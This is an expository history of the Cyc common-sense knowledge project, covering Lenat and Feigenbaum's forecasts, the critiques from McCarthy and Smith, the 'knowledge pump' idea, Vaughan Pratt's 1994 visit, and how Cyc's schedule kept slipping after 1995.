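Lenat and Feigenbaum ended by rating the evidence for their own claims. They saw "overwhelming" evidence for the Knowledge Principle and the Empirical Inquiry Hypothesis, and strong evidence for the Breadth Hypothesis. They saw a "moderate basis" for the three-stage programme, but only "suggestive" evidence that anyone could carry it out before the end of the century. They wrote that they were betting the rest of their professional lives on the three hypotheses, and that this scared them, partly because they would have preferred something more elegant.

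Lenat and Feigenbaum had least confidence in their schedule, which was slightly inconsistent. They allowed about a decade each for hand-coding and reading, after which the program would have knowledge of human breadth and depth. Counting from 1984, that would take until about 2004, so finishing within the century would have required overlapping the stages or speeding them up. According to Copeland, by 1990 Lenat was predicting such a system for the early years of the next century, and Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha put Cyc's chance of success at 50 to 60 per cent.

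### The horse at the birthday party

McCarthy sent Lenat and Feigenbaum comments on their draft in June 1987. He welcomed the paper but wanted them to deal with two matters. The first concerned Mycin, an expert system that gave advice on bacterial infections. Mycin did not represent events happening in time or the fact that bacteria are organisms. McCarthy asked whether someone could add rules for these things or would have to rewrite Mycin on a new ontology. If it had to be rewritten, he asked, would everybody have to rewrite everything every five years? He guessed that Mycin needed a new foundation, but that its rules could carry over more or less intact.

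This is a serious problem for any forecast based on a count of frames. Twenty people can enter a million frames in ten years only if the early ones remain usable. Adding new kinds of slots as needed works only if the basic design is sound. The five years spent mainly on ontology, and Lenat's later replacement of the frame language, suggest that McCarthy had asked the right question.

McCarthy's other example was a horse at a children's birthday party. Many people know about horses and about birthday parties without knowing anything that connects the two. If someone proposes to bring a horse and give the children rides, someone has to decide whether the horse is suitable for children of that age, whether the others should watch while each child takes a turn, and what to do about the ones who are frightened. Those decisions require facts from both frames and from several others, and McCarthy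 thought that only logic, or something equivalent to it, could combine them.

The conference paper contains no answer to either point. It still has misspellings that McCarthy had listed, such as "Napolean", so his comments probably came too late. Lenat and Feigenbaum did discuss the related difficulty of how a program finds the few relevant items among a million. A trillion possible pairs are not much use to a program that can't tell which ones to try. They proposed to "finesse it for now" by letting the program find analogies through long searches, then asking what extra knowledge people use to shorten the search, and adding that.

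In practice, Lenat's team moved towards McCarthy's view. McCarthy (1990) noted in *Conciliating approaches to AI* that Cyc had recently incorporated more logic, and that his puzzle about Wellington hearing of Napoleon's death had been useful to the project.

### What does a program know about pain?

McCarthy wrote that note in response to Brian Cantwell Smith, whose critical review of the paper, "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia", appeared with the longer version in 1991. In *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, an overview in the same volume, Kirsh (1991) says Smith's main concern is the assumption that one can study concepts apart from bodies and senses. On this objection, having the concept of a pen partly means being able to recognise one, pick it up and use it. If so, a frame labelled "pen" captures only a small part of the concept, and even a million frames may leave most of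 the work of AI, connecting such symbols to the world, still to be done.

Kirsh also gives the opposing argument. Creatures with different senses and limbs would each connect the concept of a pen to the world in their own way, so it seems sensible to work out the shared concepts first and leave the connections for later. Lenat and Feigenbaum took roughly this view in 1987. They planned to describe perception, emotion and movement in enough detail for Cyc to understand people who perceive, feel and move, without doing any of these things itself. That might be enough for answering questions about a newspaper story. But they also wrote that the metaphors in everyday language are eventually based on bodily basics, including pain, cold, taste and sleep. A written description seems least adequate for these concepts, and by Lenat and Feigenbaum's own account much of the rest depends on them.

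Smith also objected to the pace. In a passage that Copeland quotes, he wrote that Lenat's group proposed "to accomplish what others spend lives on" in a fairly short time. As an example of the result, Copeland cites how Cyc's builders defined a substance such as gold as the set of all its instances, meaning every gold nugget, ring and tooth. But a mathematical set exists timelessly, whereas the artificial element einsteinium did not exist until someone made it.

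The 1987 paper contains a partial defence. Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted the facts about water that encyclopedia writers assume their readers know, not a deep theory of water. Few people who buy a gold ring have a theory of substance. Lenat and Feigenbaum also thought a large knowledge base could tolerate some inconsistency as long as each part made sense locally. Copeland accepted that the flaws would probably make little difference while the knowledge base was small, but expected them to disrupt Cyc as it grew. McCarthy found Smith's review polemical and thought the rival approaches were more compatible than it implied. He asked Smith, or anyone who shared Smith's approach, for the simplest problem they thought only that approach could solve, so that supporters of the other approaches could try it.

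## What was the "knowledge pump", and had Cyc begun to learn by reading by 1995?

In 1990 Lenat set a date for Cyc to start learning by reading. That year he and R. V. Guha, the project's technical director, published a book, *Building Large Knowledge-Based Systems*, and an article, "Cyc: A Midterm Report". In a critical history of the project, Liu (2025) writes that they thought Cyc was on schedule and would be ready to learn for itself by 1995.

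The "knowledge pump" is an image for how Cyc would come to learn by reading. An old hand pump often won't draw until someone pours water into it, and after that it brings up water by itself. In his 1995 article *Cyc*, Lenat wrote that the only way forward had been to "prime the pump by manually crafting a million axioms". By axioms he meant assertions, the single statements in the knowledge base. At first people would enter everything in Cyc's formal language. Later the program would translate part of an English sentence into that language, and a person acting as tutor would finish the translation. Each new fact would make the next sentence easier to translate, until Cyc needed little help.

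Cyc needed knowledge before it could learn by reading because, as Lenat and Feigenbaum had said in 1987, grammar alone often leaves a sentence ambiguous. Lenat's examples in 1995 included "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box". Anyone who knows the usual sizes of boxes, writing pens and animal pens can tell which kind of pen each sentence means. Lenat thought statistics about which words occur together could not settle such cases.

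### How much knowledge was enough?

By 1990 Cyc had about a million assertions on about 50,000 concepts. According to Liu, Lenat and Guha estimated that this was 0.1 per cent of common sense, and thought Cyc would need 10 to 50 per cent before the pump was primed. They looked forward to a time, around 2000, when "no one would even think about having a computer" without Cyc on it.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the schedule. If a million assertions were 0.1 per cent, then 10 to 50 per cent was 100 million to 500 million, and the first million had taken five years. In 1991, *Scientific American* reported a much lower break-even threshold of about 10 million facts, which Lenat hoped Cyc would reach in 1994 or 1995. By his 1995 figures, the team had spent a person-century on about a million axioms, or 10,000 per person per year. At that pace, entering another nine million by hand would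 have taken 900 person-years, so the forecast could only have come true if entry had become much faster well before Cyc reached the threshold.

In 1995 Lenat put the critical mass at a million axioms, about as many as Cyc then had and a tenth of the 1991 figure. He said he had reached this conclusion in the early 1980s. The forecast he published with Feigenbaum in 1987 was also a million, but of frames, each of which can hold many assertions.

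The number of assertions was also a poor measure of progress, because it could fall as Cyc improved. In a mailing-list message titled *Re*, Finney (2001) says that the team had cut the knowledge base to a quarter of its size by removing redundancies, which left about half a million assertions in 1994. *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* (Whitten, 1996) gives about 400,000 "significant" assertions in a text dated September 1995. Lenat gave his figure of roughly a million two months later, so he was probably either rounding up generously or counting more kinds of statement.

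Lenat called the exact number of axioms a red herring. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, and the team could have entered a million rules such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". Instead they entered one general statement, that two professions are usually independent unless one is a kind of the other, plus about a thousand simple facts such as "Surgeons are doctors". This is a good reason to ignore the count, but it also undermines the idea that a million axioms would be enough.

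### From articles to "white space"

The team had also changed what they were encoding. The 1985 plan was to work through encyclopedia articles and write down what each article's writer had assumed. By 1990, recording those assumptions had become the main task. Encyclopedias don't mention that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a table isn't a table, because their readers already know these things. Lenat later described the work as "automating the white space in documents".

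The change was sensible, since Cyc could not understand the articles without this knowledge. But it removed the clearest measure of progress in the original plan, which was how many of the 30,000 articles Cyc contained. Progress was now harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the things people consider too obvious to state.

The team often discovered a missing fact only when Cyc reached an absurd conclusion. In one early case, Cyc inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue. Someone had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but nobody had thought to add that a statue must roughly keep its original shape.

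### From frames to logic

Cyc's language changed at about the same time. Frames and slots work well for stating that coke is grey, but badly for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things. Frames were also awkward for statements about what people believe or want, for statements about other statements, and for general claims such as "Every married person married someone". In a simplified form of logic, these are easy to write:

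```
between(Austin, Dallas, SanAntonio)

for every x:
  if married(x), then there is some y
  such that marriedTo(x, y)
```

Whitten credits Guha with converting Cyc from frames to a system of logical assertions, and describes the frame-based version as "pre-1991".

A general program for reasoning in such an expressive language is slow. The team therefore decided that people would enter knowledge in the expressive language and Cyc would translate it into simpler forms, each with its own faster method of inference. Lenat later recalled that Cyc had two such forms in 1986 and 20 by 1990. He and his colleagues also gave up completeness, accepting that Cyc would sometimes miss a conclusion that followed from its knowledge.

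They also dropped the numbers that had originally recorded how likely each assertion was to be true. With dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, a tiny difference between two guesses could determine which rule took precedence. The new version treated most assertions as true by default, let people state that one was more likely than another, and compared the arguments for and against a conclusion.

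Cyc also needed contexts because many assertions hold only under certain assumptions. For example, you can usually see a person's nose but not their heart, yet in total darkness you can see neither, and during heart surgery you may see the heart. The early system put all assertions into one pool, where they could contradict one another. The new system assigned each assertion to one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions, such as adequate light. To use an assertion in another context, Cyc had to bring along any assumptions that the two contexts didn't share.

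In 1987 McCarthy had asked whether everybody would have to rewrite everything every five years, and this rewrite came roughly six years into the project. The project lost some progress, but Lenat thought it was better to make even fundamental changes than to build on a language that wouldn't last. The 1985 plan had allowed for a redesign, but not for the time it would take from a fixed ten-year schedule.

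### What did Vaughan Pratt find in 1994?

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the project in 1994 with a long list of questions for Cyc. Shawn Stoffer's student paper *Cyc* (2000) gives a typical one. Tom is taller than Dick by 3 inches, and Harry is 2 inches shorter than Dick. From this, Cyc had to work out the difference in height between Tom and Harry. It also had to say whether Tom could be taller than himself or shorter than Dick.

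Pratt hardly got to ask them. According to Finney, who summarised Pratt's account seven years later, the demonstrations made it obvious that the questions were far too hard. Finney lists some of the gaps that Pratt found:

| What Cyc had | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Bread is food | Bread is not a drink |
| Lack of food causes hunger, and people can die of starvation | Hunger and starvation are related |
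| The relative sizes of the planets | Their actual sizes |
| The Earth has an atmosphere | The sky is blue |

The sizes of the planets matter least, since a person can look them up in an encyclopedia. The gap about bread is more serious. Cyc had no general rule that food and drink are normally different things, though one rule would have covered every food and every drink. A year later, Lenat described the same use of one general rule in place of many specific ones for occupations.

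Finney's impression was that Cyc was good at combining the facts it had and could find inconsistencies between databases. But little seemed to follow from most facts, so a good answer depended on whether somebody had happened to enter the right one. If Finney was right, Cyc was still brittle when it came to everyday knowledge, which was supposed to cure brittleness in other programs.

Any knowledge base would have gaps, and a handful of them doesn't show what share of common sense was missing. Pratt concluded that his expectations had been too high. Finney blamed Lenat's optimistic reports for those expectations. He also thought it a bad sign that he could find no later invitation for an outsider to see how much Cyc had improved.

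### Could Cyc read by 1995?

Cyc could translate some English into its own language by then, but it had not begun to learn by reading.

The best evidence that Cyc had begun to learn by reading is Guha and Lenat's article in the July 1994 issue of *Communications of the ACM*. They wrote that in March Cyc's syntax module could handle about 75 per cent of the sentences in the news stories of a typical issue of *USA Today*. If Cyc also had all the proper names in a sentence, another module could usually work out the meaning, about as well as the people who entered knowledge by hand. "Usually" must mean more than half, so on these figures Cyc could translate at least three-eighths of the sentences whose names it had, which would have been impressive for 1994.

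But this was the team's own estimate, and they published little that would let anyone check it. Liu searched the literature from Cyc's whole history and found only four examples of English sentences that Cyc had translated. One, from Pratt's visit, was "A girl is on a white lounge chair", and another was "Bill Clinton sleeps". Neither has the kind of ambiguity that Lenat gave as the reason for building Cyc.

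Translating a sentence is only part of learning from it. The program also has to decide whether the statement is true, how generally it holds, which context it belongs in, and what to do if it contradicts something already in the knowledge base. Lenat's 1995 article has no example of Cyc doing this with ordinary text. People had written the million axioms by hand, and Cyc had inferred millions more from them.

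The article's closest example of learning involved databases. Cyc was meant to work out what a column labelled "INC" stood for in somebody else's database, asking the user to confirm if necessary. In one prototype, a user began filling in a blank table, and Cyc worked out what each column meant, then looked for the missing entries in other databases. A second prototype found errors that ordinary software would miss, such as an employee hired before they were born. Both are useful, and the second clearly relies on common sense, but neither involves reading ordinary text such as a newspaper.

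Lenat did not claim to have met the date. He wrote that Cyc was "moving toward the transition point" at which it could support language understanding and machine learning, and that his hopes for both in the next ten years were "very high". This moved the deadline from about 1995 to some time before 2005. He also left open whether most of the applications he listed needed Cyc. He wrote that nobody knew how far a simpler system would get, and that only experience would settle the question.

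In 1990, Guha and Lenat imagined Cyc on every computer. By 1993, their short-term goals were more modest. Replying to reviews of their book in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that Cyc's most promising early uses were in "relatively 'mundane' problems", such as smarter spreadsheets, directed marketing and access to several databases at once.

MCC's ten years of funding for the project were due to end in 1994, but MCC extended the funding to the end of 1995. In January 1995 Lenat's group formed a separate company, Cycorp, to continue the work. Stoffer thought the spin-off meant that the group considered Cyc mature enough to sell, and found that hard to reconcile with Pratt's visit. The end of MCC's funding is at least as good an explanation, since the group would have needed customers whether or not Cyc was ready.

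In 1995, when reading was supposed to start replacing hand entry, a small team was still putting Cyc's reading software back together. Whitten lists 13 Cycorp staff besides Lenat, who may not all have been full-time. Three of them joined that year and worked on language. Two colleagues had just completely rebuilt Cyc's language software to run with the latest version of the system, and Guha had left for Apple at the end of 1994.

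### What happened after 1995?

The date continued to move:

| When | Forecast or report |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The pump would be primed by 1995 |
| 1995 | High hopes for language understanding and learning within ten years |
| 2001 | With help from the public, Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007, and by 2011 would have learned everything people collectively know |
| 2006 | An automatic system for gathering facts produced correct sentences about half the time |
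| 2023 | People still checked every axiom by hand before it went in |

Lenat eventually described the main job as nearly finished. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016), he gave "the doneness of Cyc" as part of the reason a company called Lucid was now selling it, though he said work remained, mostly in specialist fields such as finance and oncology. Liu concludes that Cyc failed. By Liu's count, it reached about 30 million assertions after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. That is 15,000 assertions per person-year, only 50% more than in 1995, which suggests that people were still adding most of the knowledge themselves. Liu does find that the cost of an assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. The knowledge pump could explain the drop, but it could equally be that business rules a customer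 has already written down are easier to enter than common sense.

Cyc did have successes. Finney mentions a Pentagon test in July 1998 in which each team was given 300 pages of data to enter and then answered questions about it. According to Cycorp, Cyc scored higher than all the other systems combined. Finney thought this showed skill at combining facts that people had just entered, rather than common sense. Former employees disagree about what later projects showed. Some praise the company's work on large-scale inference, while one recalls that programmers hand-wrote special procedures to produce answers that Lenat believed Cyc had worked out from general principles.

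Language models have since learned to read without a hand-built knowledge base, by predicting words in large amounts of text. They now routinely handle sentences like the ones about the pen and the box, which Lenat thought statistics could not resolve. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) defends the older approach on different grounds, arguing that machine learning finds correlations rather than causes, requires a lot of data and can't explain its results. In a 2023 paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Lenat accepted that ChatGPT and Google's Bard were often better than Cyc at understanding English, and hoped that such systems could translate text into Cyc's language. Liu points out that this conflicts with Lenat's argument, because if translation requires common sense, the language models must already have some. Lenat could reply that understanding a sentence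 is easier than reasoning reliably about it, and he and Marcus still argued that language models could not be trusted to reason.
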